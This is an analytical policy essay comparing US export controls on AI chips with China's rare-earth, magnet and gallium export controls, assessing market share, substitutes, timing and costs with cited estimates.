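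When both sides fear the highest level of escalation, the result can depend on which of them can commit itself to escalating. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with a crisis in which two players each decide whether to escalate. If only one escalates, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both do, each loses 5. In the outcome Slantchev finds most reasonable, each player escalates with a probability of 20 percent, so both escalate 4 percent of the time, and each can expect to lose 0.2 on average. But if one player first makes it impossible for itself to back down, the other's best choice is to yield, and the committed player gains 1. Since mutual escalation hurts both equally, the committed player's advantage doesn't come from being able to do more harm.

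The same tactic works in the three-rung example. With a stake of 8, B loses because A knows that B would fold after a full cut-off. If B could make folding impossible before A chose whether to escalate, escalation would bring A a certain loss of 10, so A would give way. A would respond in the same way to a B that was determined to hold out. Slantchev notes that many countries have procedures that automatically impose tariffs when another country subsidises its exports. Binding a government to a long cut-off is harder, because one official can reverse an export ban with a signature, as Trump did for ZTE.

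Fear of the most severe measures also leaves room for smaller ones. If a few Chinese firms lost their chips, Beijing might not respond with a general magnet embargo, and Washington might not risk one over a few hundred altered processors. Either could therefore expect to get away with a limited move, provided it knew what the other would regard as limited. Governments often misjudge this. In 1995 NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in Bosnia purely because they suited the job, and RAND reports that Serbian leaders took this for a major escalation. Something similar may have happened in 2025, when the US Commerce Department tightened its export-control regulations and Beijing responded with a plan to restrict worldwide sales of products containing Chinese rare earths.

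## What cutting off AI chips does, and how fast

An American ban on chip sales would leave every AI chip already in China running. Developers have kept using earlier generations of chips to train leading models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The ban would instead limit growth. A firm that expected to double its computing next year would have only its existing chips, so it would delay a training run or serve fewer customers. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, reports that Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent have already postponed major training runs because they lacked the best processors.

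How much a ban would hurt therefore depends on how fast China is adding computing capacity and where that capacity comes from. The damage would be slow, with the main exception of rented computing, which the owner of the chips can cut off at once.

### Where China gets its computing

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would match the processing power of a mixed stock. In October 2026 IFP forecast China's total by adding up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. The figures below come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post's coverage. The middle row is calculated by subtraction.

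| Millions of H100-equivalents | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Everything else | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 |

IFP forecast that rented chips would make up nearly a third of the total by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). About 65 percent of the total would run on chips designed in the United States. IFP made the forecast before Washington restricted renting in November, so the figures don't account for that restriction.

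If China lost all its rented computing by the end of 2027 and everything else went to plan, it would still have 6.0 million H100-equivalents, about 30 percent more than its total in 2026. That would be a third less than planned, which is a serious loss but would not cause a visible breakdown.

Other estimates of the starting point are lower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the same kinds of chips and gets about 2.8 million, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion piece estimates how much computing China's AI workloads need and also gets about 2.8 million. Its writer already knew the first total and admits to much guesswork, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

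Smuggling is the hardest channel to measure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced GPUs into China in 2024. Its median estimate was about 140,000, which Camba puts at 6 to 10 percent of the country's AI computing. Camba considers that too little to make up for the shortfall in high-end chips.

A later estimate makes that conclusion doubtful. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites evidence from indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimates a total between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing power China had. It is also more than 7 percent of IFP's total for 2027 (7 percent is about 620,000), so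 IFP either counts only recent smuggling or believes there was less of it.

Smuggling would also continue after a formal cut-off. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace routes that were still active in September 2026, including university purchases and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

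Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms legally rented such chips, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

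The US government restricted this trade on 19 November 2026 with an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere if it knows that the receiving data centre will provide significant computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers changes of use after shipment, so if a data centre starts with local customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, its owner or operator then needs a licence.

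"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, less than 0.1% of the million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms rent in all.

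The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as one system. An operator might therefore serve Chinese customers without a licence from many small sites, as long as it kept them separate and outside the countries with stricter rules. Such sites could run models that answer users' questions reasonably well, but they would be much less useful for training a large model, which needs thousands of chips constantly exchanging data.

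The rule still allows some renting. Officials will review licence applications case by case, and commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, need no licence. An operator can end access in a day, but data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

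Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of the final customer, because Washington considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also gives foreign chip plants fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer falls outside the controls on AI chips. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter export controls. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the terms.

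Enforcement may be the weak point. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this showed the Commerce Department had resisted the rule to the end. The department now has to enforce it, though it did add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026).

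### Finished chips

In January 2026 the US government made it easier to sell chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves the United States. IFP estimates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits.

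Withdrawing those licences would take effect at the next delivery. Rhodium Group modelled a scenario in which Washington does this and also robustly enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access. American computing in 2027 would then be 12 times what Chinese firms could use, instead of six times. If the American total is the same in both cases, Chinese firms would have half as much computing as they otherwise would. This fits IFP's forecast fairly well, since renting and smuggling alone make up almost 40 percent of it. But Epoch AI's smuggling figures suggest that there has been little robust enforcement so far.

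Halving China's computing would not necessarily halve the capability of its AI models. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes this partly to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's government could also protect its best model for some time by taking chips from other users to supply one laboratory, though those users would have less computing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough computing for at least one laboratory to match American capabilities, and puts leading American training runs at about 100,000 GPUs.

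The harm from falling behind also depends on what AI can do in the meantime. Rhodium describes a dispute over whether AI systems that build their own successors would give the leading country a decisive advantage or have more gradual effects. If a decisive advantage is close, losing a year's growth could matter more to Beijing than any shortage of goods. Otherwise, the delay would be damaging but tolerable.

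### Memory, design software and chipmaking machines

In Rhodium's enforcement scenario, the size of the American lead by 2030 depends mostly on how fast China's own factories expand chip production. The lead grows to 17-fold if production expands slowly and shrinks to fivefold if it expands quickly. Washington can slow that expansion by withholding what the factories need, but this takes longer to have an effect than cutting off chips.

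Cutting off high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has the earliest effect. HBM is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A Chinese manufacturer can keep assembling AI chips until its stock of foreign HBM runs out, after which it depends on smuggling and Chinese suppliers.

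Memory appears to be a tighter limit than processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Chinese plants could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) a year for Huawei's Ascend AI chips if they used all their suitable capacity. Yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing output in 2026, and thinks the share could stay around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100.

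The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar figure by assuming very high production, with Huawei making 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output would still fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

These percentages show how far behind Huawei is, but they are a poor measure of China's dependence, since Nvidia supplies the whole world. IFP's forecast implies that about 35 percent of China's computing at the end of 2027 would come from chips designed outside the United States, presumably mostly Chinese ones. Huawei is also moving faster than outsiders expected. IFP had thought Huawei would have no chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, but in September 2026 Huawei said its Ascend 960DT would be available in the first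 quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Whether Huawei can make many of them depends, again, on memory.

Engineers use design software to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip, and a few mostly American suppliers dominate the market. If Chinese designers lost access to it, factories could keep making chips from finished designs, so the damage would first appear in the next generation of chips, perhaps a year or more later. Suppliers usually license the software for a fixed term, and the program checks the licence, so installed copies can stop working. Chinese designers could respond by using pirated copies, much as a chip's owner might tamper with its controls.

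Export controls on chipmaking equipment take the longest to have an effect, because a plant can keep using the machines it already has. Refusing to sell new ones mainly limits what China can make several years later. American and allied firms control roughly 90 percent of the market for this equipment, according to Camba. The Council on Foreign Relations says the controls have held SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC began mass-producing in 2018.

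Servicing is the exception, because chipmaking machines need spare parts and regular adjustment by specialists. If suppliers withdrew both, output would probably start to fall within months as machines broke down. The United States would need the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate, since their firms make many of the machines.

### How an expiring licence would change the timing

If a governed chip's licence lasted 30 days, refusing to renew it would stop the chip within a month. By IFP's figures, ending foreign rentals at the end of 2027 would immediately remove about 32 percent of China's computing power. Stopping every American-designed chip as well would raise that loss to about 65 percent, and firms would lose services they were already running.

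Washington couldn't get that result in 2027, because it can't add a licence to the ordinary chips already in Chinese data centres. If chips remain useful for training leading models for about four years, governed chips would take roughly that long to replace the present stock, even if China bought no others. The control could also cover smuggled chips if it applied wherever a chip went, but smugglers would have the strongest reason to tamper with it.

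A shorter licence makes the penalty faster and gives the target less time to find other chips or work out how to defeat the control, but an ordinary fault in the renewal system could then shut down honest customers. Whatever its length, the licence makes a cut-off more damaging to the target. In the three-rung example, this would help State A, but it would also give State B a stronger reason to tamper with the chips or to refuse them in the first place.

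### What a cut-off costs the sellers

Nvidia has already suddenly lost Chinese sales once, when the Trump administration blocked its H20 chip in April 2025. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* criticized the block as a tactic that might buy time but was not a grand strategy. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. It told investors the block would reduce revenue by about $8 billion the next quarter, but still forecast $45 billion in sales.

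Nvidia can probably recover much of such a loss by selling to other buyers. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to show that sales to China won't leave American buyers short of chips, which suggests that supply is tight. Makers of chipmaking equipment are more exposed. China accounted for more than a third of 2024 sales at both ASML and Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, and few other countries are building as many chip plants.

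A cut-off also has a drawback that takes longer to appear. Camba argues that Chinese purchases help pay for the next generation of American chips, which keeps China dependent. Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that a ban would speed up China's efforts to supply itself. Rhodium's other scenario gives a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would give up to keep China dependent. In it, Washington lets Chinese firms rent computing from the large American cloud companies, and the American lead falls from a peak of seven times in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030. In return, Washington would have leverage it could use within a day.

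### Whether China wants the chips

Threatening to cut off chips works only if the buyer wants to keep buying them, and Beijing has often acted as if it does not. In July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied there were any backdoors. Chinese officials then urged firms to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

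Beijing did not welcome the H200 either. By January 2026 it had signalled that it would limit access to the chip, according to Camba, who doubted that it could do so without imposing heavy costs on Chinese firms. In December 2026 Rhodium still described Beijing as trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant. Yet Beijing seems to want the option of buying them. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that China saw Trump's support for Huang as "a huge victory" because it showed that Trump believes in selling technology to China.

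Chinese firms have been much keener on Western chips than their government has. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western hardware. The scale of renting and smuggling since then suggests that firms still want these chips. Huawei said in February 2026 that its chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales in China, but this is partly because Nvidia could sell so few there.

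This difference affects the incentive to tamper. A firm that depends on Nvidia chips has reason to fear losing them, even if officials in Beijing would welcome the push towards Chinese suppliers. But governed chips would make those officials more reluctant to allow purchases at all, because an expiring licence closely resembles what the regulator accused Nvidia of hiding in the H20, and Washington would be announcing it publicly.

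### AI chips and the three tests

AI chips pass Fishman's market-share test if US allies cooperate. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and the machines needed to catch up come almost entirely from the United States and its allies. China's dependence is lower than the global figures suggest, at about 65 percent of its computing in IFP's forecast, and could fall further if Chinese memory production improves.

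The result of the test of substitutes depends on the period. China can't replace American chips at anything like the same scale within two or three years, but it hardly needs to in the first three months because its installed chips keep working. By contrast, the mask shortage of 2020 came first, and substitutes followed soon after.

On the third test, leaving aside retaliation, the United States could do China considerable harm at a moderate cost to itself. Nvidia can sell most of its chips elsewhere, though toolmakers would suffer more. But most of the harm to China would come after a year or more, and its size depends on how much Beijing values being near the AI frontier. In a dispute lasting only a few months, the United States has a chokepoint mainly over the computing power that Chinese firms rent.

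## What cutting off minerals and magnets does, and how fast

Cutting off magnets does damage much sooner than cutting off chips. Buyers who are cut off from AI chips can keep using the ones they have, but a car factory needs new magnets for every car it builds, and carmakers hold small stocks because they rely on just-in-time deliveries. On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. In May its magnet exports were about 70 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the International Monetary Fund working paper *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions* (Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues, 2026).

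### From ore to magnet

The 17 rare earths are chemically similar metals that occur together in the same ores. Most are not especially scarce, but they are hard to separate, as Sanderson (2026) explains in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*. A mine produces a concentrate that contains them all. A separation plant turns the concentrate into an oxide of each metal, which can take hundreds of chemical stages, and a refinery turns the oxides into metals and alloys. A magnet maker then grinds an alloy of rare earths, iron and boron into powder, presses it and heats it until the grains fuse.

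Most of these magnets contain neodymium and praseodymium, two of the more plentiful "light" rare earths. The magnets lose their magnetism at high temperatures unless the maker adds a small amount of a heavy rare earth, usually dysprosium or terbium. Those used in electric-car motors and missile controls therefore need heavy rare earths, but many magnets that stay cool do not.

Bogmans and colleagues give these figures for China's share of world output. The figure for heavy rare-earth mining includes Myanmar, whose mines supply Chinese processors.

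| China's share, in percent | Light rare earths | Heavy rare earths |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 58 | 98 |
| Separation into oxides | 88 | 97 |
| Refining into metal | 93 | 95 |

China also makes at least 90 percent of the magnets. Sanderson gives 94 percent for the most common kind, sintered neodymium magnets.

Other countries have opened many mines since 2010, when China mined 97 percent of the world's light rare earths. This has done little to reduce their dependence on China, because most of the concentrate still goes there for separation. Building a separation plant takes a lot of capital, years of permitting and rare technical expertise, and China has restricted exports of the processing technology since at least 2002.

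Magnet production is easier to expand, since companies in the United States, Japan and Europe already make magnets on a smaller scale, but these companies face higher costs. A Chinese company that exports magnets can reclaim the 13 percent value-added tax on its materials, while a foreign magnet maker that buys Chinese oxides or metals gets no refund. The Australian producer Lynas calculated in 2022 that magnet makers outside China paid 13 to 20 percent more for Chinese rare earths than those inside the country.

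China's own weak point is heavy rare-earth ore. It has depleted its deposits and closed most of its mines because of pollution and illegal digging, and much of its supply now comes from Myanmar. In October 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel force, seized important mining areas near the Chinese border and put a 20 percent levy on exports. In March 2025 shipments to China fell to just over 300 metric tons, 89 percent less than a year earlier. In April Beijing restricted its own exports of heavy rare earths. Sanderson suggests that it may have wanted to keep scarce material for Chinese factories as well as to pressure Washington.

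### Gallium, germanium and antimony

In 2024 China produced 98 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, 68 percent of its germanium and 48 percent of its antimony, according to CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths*. Gallium compounds go into radar and power electronics, and the world uses less than 700 tons of gallium a year. Producers recover most of it from the liquid left over from processing bauxite, or aluminium ore, and Chinese authorities encouraged the country's huge aluminium industry to install the recovery equipment. A single Chinese company, Sunresin, makes as much as 90 percent of the resin that extracts gallium most cheaply. In January 2025 Beijing also put the extraction technology under export control.

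China's position in the other two metals is weaker. If it stopped exporting antimony, buyers could still compete for the half of world output that comes from elsewhere. Individual companies may still be hurt. After China restricted antimony, the German adhesives maker Henkel declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control prevented it from making deliveries.

China has required licences to export gallium and germanium since August 2023. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals and antimony to the United States and forbade anyone in any country to send Chinese supplies there. By May 2025 gallium cost $687 a kilogram in Rotterdam, over 150 percent more than before the controls.

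### How the licensing system works

The Chinese exporter applies for the licence, but much of the information must come from its customers. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*, exporters of the seven rare earths must declare the end users before shipment. For gallium, exporters must also give the Ministry of Commerce details of how their customers will use it. If a motor manufacturer in Ohio buys magnets through a distributor, the Chinese factory can't complete its application until the distributor identifies the manufacturer, and officials may also want to know who buys the motors.

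The ministry can approve the application, refuse it or leave it pending. A delay can stop a foreign production line as effectively as a refusal, without Beijing having to announce or defend an embargo. South Korean firms told CSIS that they had waited months for gallium licences and that the ministry had refused some. China can justify further questions on security grounds, because rare earths have both civilian and military uses and many foreign manufacturers serve both markets. It can also process one country's applications faster than another's.

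The delays also affected products that were not on the list. Exports of ordinary neodymium magnets, which contain no heavy rare earths and needed no licence, fell in spring 2025. Bogmans and colleagues take the size of the drop as a sign of a temporary disruption across the whole system.

After a few months of applications, Beijing could also work out which foreign factories depend on which Chinese materials, how much they use and whether they are building up stocks. It could then put pressure on a missile supplier while leaving a washing-machine factory alone, or choose the factory whose closure would cause the most trouble. In Farrell and Newman's terms, licensing gives China a panopticon effect over rare earths.

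In late November 2025 China introduced general licences, which let an exporter make several shipments under a one-year permit, according to Metalnomist's *China's rare earth magnet exports slip in 2025 as controls tighten* (2026). Washington had said these licences would in effect end the April controls. But the US Geological Survey's *Yttrium* (2026) reports that the controls remained in force in December and that only selected exporters had received the new permits. A general licence makes trade easier while relations are good, but Beijing can return to checking every shipment without passing a new law.

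### The rules of April and October 2025

The April controls covered samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, along with their compounds, their alloys and the magnets that contain them. They left out neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in most magnets. Buyers could still obtain those two, but needed permission for the additions that let magnets work at high temperatures.

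On 9 October Beijing announced much broader rules. It added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list, and extended its restrictions to processing equipment and technology and to skilled Chinese workers who might help foreign projects. From 1 December a foreign company would also have needed a Chinese licence to export a product that contained more than 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths or was made with Chinese production technology, as Ma (2025) reported in *China’s rare earth controls can ‘forbid any country on Earth from participating’*. A German company selling motors to an American factory might have needed permission from Beijing.

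The rule worked much like the American foreign direct product rules and had a similar purpose. If China stopped selling magnets to the United States alone, Americans could still buy them through Germany or Japan. The 0.1 percent rule would have made such resale illegal under Chinese law. It would have been difficult to enforce because manufacturers often do not know where the tiny amounts of rare earths in their components come from. In November 2025, as part of a deal with Washington, China suspended the October rules before the rule on foreign goods took effect, but it kept the April controls.

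### Which factories stopped, and when

Magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025. Sanderson reports that some car and industrial manufacturers cut production and several shut down production lines temporarily. On 4 June, two months after the controls began, the European association of car-parts suppliers warned of "significant disruption". American carmakers also reduced output.

Exports recovered from June onward. China exported 62,585 tons of rare earths in 2025, 12.9 percent more than in 2024 and the most since at least 2014, according to Mining Weekly's *China's 2025 rare earth exports hit highest since at least 2014*. Magnet exports fell only slightly that year.

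Those totals don't show how differently China treated its customers. In November 2025, magnet shipments to Europe were 60 percent higher than a year before, while American imports were 11 percent lower, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. American imports of compounds and metals fell much more. The Silverado Policy Accelerator (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 56 tons shipped to the United States from May 2025 to February 2026, down from 792 tons in the same months a year earlier.

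Yttrium is the most extreme case. Engine makers use it in coatings that stop hot metal parts from melting. China's exports to the United States fell from 333 tons in the eight months before the controls to 17 tons between April and December 2025, or from more than 40 tons a month to about two. By March 2026 some aerospace suppliers had temporarily stopped production. Bogmans and colleagues cite a rise of up to 4,400 percent in the European price during 2025.

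*China approved large exports of rare earth vital for US aerospace* (Jackson, 2026) reports that China allowed a single shipment of 60 tons in March 2026, 50% more than it had sent to the United States in total since the controls began. At the rate before the controls, that would have lasted about six weeks. Silverado Policy Accelerator reported in July that deliveries were small in the other months of the first half of 2026, when the European Union and South Korea received the most.

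Magnet users ran short within weeks, while yttrium users seem to have lasted considerably longer, probably by drawing on their stocks. The yttrium case also shows that China can use a narrow restriction on a little-known material to keep supplies to one country low for more than a year while supplies to other customers recover.

### Would losing neodymium cost 2.2 percent of GDP?

Fishman writes that, according to researchers at the US Geological Survey (USGS), a 30 percent loss of the United States' neodymium supply would cut American GDP by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. By this estimate, China could do enormous damage by giving up part of the $3.4 billion a year it earns from exporting rare earths and magnets.

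It most likely comes from a model that three of the agency's researchers, Manley, Alonso and Nassar, published in 2022 in *A model to assess industry vulnerability to disruptions in mineral commodity supplies*. The model linked 56 mineral commodities to the industries that used them in 2012. It then used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and an optimisation routine to calculate how far output would fall if supplies shrank. It was meant to compare how vulnerable industries were to losing different minerals, and it did not estimate how likely any disruption was.

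A similar claim about gallium suggests that the neodymium figure isn't a percentage of GDP. Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, in *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains*, cite a 2022 analysis by USGS experts in which a 30 percent loss of gallium reduces economic output by $602 billion, "or 2.1 percent" of GDP. But $602 billion is 2.1 percent of about $28.7 trillion, and American GDP in 2012 was only about $16 trillion. The $28.7 trillion is probably gross output, which adds up the sales of every industry and so counts a magnet again in the price of the motor and the car. If the neodymium figure has the same origin, it too is a percentage of gross output.

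Using a newer model, USGS researchers Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* that losing all Chinese neodymium for a year would cost the United States $383 million of GDP. That is less than a thousandth of the figure Fishman uses, even though the disruption is larger.

Their calculation begins with the supply that would disappear. They divide American net imports from China by the sum of those imports and all production outside China, and call the result *n*. Next they find the price at which supply and demand balance again. If *p* is the new price divided by the old one, and *s* and *d* measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price, then *p* solves

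*p*ˢ − *p*⁻ᵈ = *n*

and the shortage that remains is 1 − *p*⁻ᵈ. When spare capacity elsewhere isn't enough, they cap supply and let the price rise further. For a year without Russian palladium, for example, they calculate a 24 percent price rise and a shortage of about 5 percent, because South African producers could expand.

In the last step they apply the shortage and the higher price to 402 American industries, assuming that businesses stay as close as they can to their old pattern of buying and selling. They also split each industry into a part that uses the mineral and a part that doesn't, so a shortage of gallium doesn't shrink the output of chips that contain none. This split may be one reason the estimates fell so far.

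In the new model, the greatest losses come from rare earths. A year without Chinese samarium would cost $4.5 billion, compared with $2.1 billion for lutetium, $1.8 billion for terbium and $1.6 billion for dysprosium. With gadolinium and yttrium included, the total for six of the seven metals that China restricted in April 2025 is about $11 billion, or 0.04 percent of GDP. This sum is rough because Nassar and colleagues model each loss separately.

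These estimates are probably too low for a real confrontation. Nassar and colleagues assume that the United States could buy whatever producers outside China make, but those producers make hardly any heavy rare earths. They also infer spare capacity from past output where they lack data on it. Losing several metals at once would also be worse than the separate estimates imply, because a manufacturer could not replace one scarce metal with another.

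Bogmans and colleagues at the IMF model an 80 percent cut in all rare earths and magnets. When firms can hardly substitute anything, which the team considers realistic for the first year, GDP falls by 1.5 percent in the United States, 1.8 percent in Japan and 1.2 percent in Germany. American car production falls by 9 percent. If firms have more than five years to adjust, the average GDP loss across the six countries studied is only 0.006 percent. Almost all of the difference depends on how easily manufacturers can replace rare earths with other inputs.

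| Source | Disruption | Loss to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Fishman, citing USGS researchers | 30% of neodymium | 2.2% of GDP |
| Nassar and colleagues | All Chinese neodymium for a year | $383 million |
| Nassar and colleagues | All Chinese samarium for a year | $4.5 billion |
| Bogmans and colleagues | 80% of all rare earths and magnets | 1.5% of GDP in the short run |

The IMF paper also gives a reason to doubt the 2.2 percent figure. It calculates that American production that directly depends on any rare earth equaled 0.8 percent of GDP in 2017. Even if losing 30 percent of the neodymium stopped 30 percent of that production, the direct loss would be 0.24 percent of GDP. To reach 2.2 percent, the loss would have to grow about ninefold as it spread to other industries.

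Events in 2025 fit the lower estimates better, though they are a weak test because the magnet shortage was brief and manufacturers had some stocks. If losses grew in proportion to the shortage, a 70 percent fall in magnet supplies would, on Fishman's figure, have reduced output by about 5 percent while it lasted, but the American economy grew in the second quarter of 2025. These events can't rule out the IMF estimate, since two months of losses at a rate of 1.5 percent would take only a quarter of a percent off the year's GDP.

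Estimates for gallium have fallen in the same way. In 2024 USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* put the cost of a total Chinese gallium ban at $3.1 billion (range $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion). The 2025 estimate is $1.4 billion. *Beyond Rare Earths* reports the 2024 estimate as $8 billion, the top of its range, while CSIS's *From Mine to Microchip* repeats the older $602 billion estimate.

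Fishman's conclusion still holds without his number. Even $11 billion is more than three times what China earns from all its exports of rare earths and magnets. A government may also care more about which factories close than about GDP, and idle car plants would put pressure on Washington long before a 1.5 percent loss showed up in GDP data.

### How minerals affect the chip supply

China has often restricted mineral exports in response to restrictions on chips. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025) finds that the controls of 2023 and 2024 were mainly a response to American limits on semiconductor technology. China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports came one day after the United States added 140 Chinese semiconductor firms to the Entity List.

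China chose its materials well, because chipmakers are among the main users. Semiconductor manufacturers would bear more than 40 percent of the American losses from a gallium and germanium ban, according to USGS. Chipmakers also use yttrium, and Jackson reports that the yttrium shortage stopped production at some semiconductor firms and in aerospace. Chipmaking machines contain precision motors with rare-earth magnets, so the October rules could have required a Dutch toolmaker to ask Beijing's permission before shipping a machine to Taiwan or Arizona. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, said at the time that the United States could deny China current chips, but that China could make the next generation much harder to build.

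AI processors are made of silicon, so losing gallium would not stop TSMC from producing them. But data centres also need hard drives, which contain rare-earth magnets, and power supplies, which increasingly use gallium nitride because it wastes less electricity. Shortages of these parts would delay new data centres but leave existing ones running, as a cut-off of AI chips would.

China would also suffer if it damaged the chip industry, because its factories still buy foreign chipmaking machines and its AI firms still rent foreign computing power. A magnet shortage at a toolmaker would delay Chinese orders too, unless Beijing licensed magnets for those orders alone. The end-user declarations might give Beijing enough information to try this.

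### What withholding minerals costs China

Cutting off only the United States would cost China even less than the $3.4 billion it earns worldwide. American buyers imported only about $120 million of rare earths from China in 2024, according to estimates by the bank Macquarie cited in *China’s critical minerals curb has billion-dollar impact on US GDP*. That figure excludes magnets, which are worth more but are also a tiny part of China's trade.

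Gallium became cheaper inside China after the controls, because producers could not export their surplus and solar-panel makers needed less of it. Neodymium and praseodymium, which China did not restrict, became more expensive there, raising costs for Chinese magnet makers. Sanderson attributes the rise to growing demand from makers of electric cars, wind turbines and robots, and to tight supply, which Beijing manages through production quotas. China also imported 24 percent less rare-earth material in 2025, after the trouble in Myanmar and after the American mining company MP Materials decided to stop sending it ore.

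Outside China, prices of the seven metals under export controls rose far above Chinese prices. The controls may therefore help some of China's industries, since a Chinese motor manufacturer can buy dysprosium more cheaply than its foreign competitors. The main long-term drawback for Beijing is that the price gap also makes mines and refineries in other countries more profitable.

A general embargo would hurt China more than the selective controls of 2025 did. Chinese magnet makers would lose foreign customers, and the shortage would also hit Europe, Japan and South Korea, giving their governments a reason to side with Washington. Beijing can avoid much of this by continuing to supply those countries, as it did with yttrium exports to the European Union and South Korea, though not Japan, in the first half of 2026. But then it has to stop its foreign customers from reselling to Americans, which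 was the purpose of the 0.1 percent rule.

### Minerals and the three tests

China's market share meets Fishman's standard of near 90 percent for heavy rare earths, most refined light rare earths, magnets and gallium. Its share of germanium is well below that and its share of antimony is lower still, but both are large enough for a cutoff to cause shortages and high prices.

Heavy rare earths are the hardest to replace. Bogmans and colleagues cite an index on which 100 means no adequate substitute exists. Heavy rare earths score 78, and elements other than rare earths average 57. Dysprosium currently has no substitute in magnets. Manufacturers can redesign some products to use weaker magnets or none, but not in the few weeks it took for production lines to stop in 2025. China therefore has a chokepoint even in a three-month dispute, when most of the harm from losing American chips would still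 be to come.

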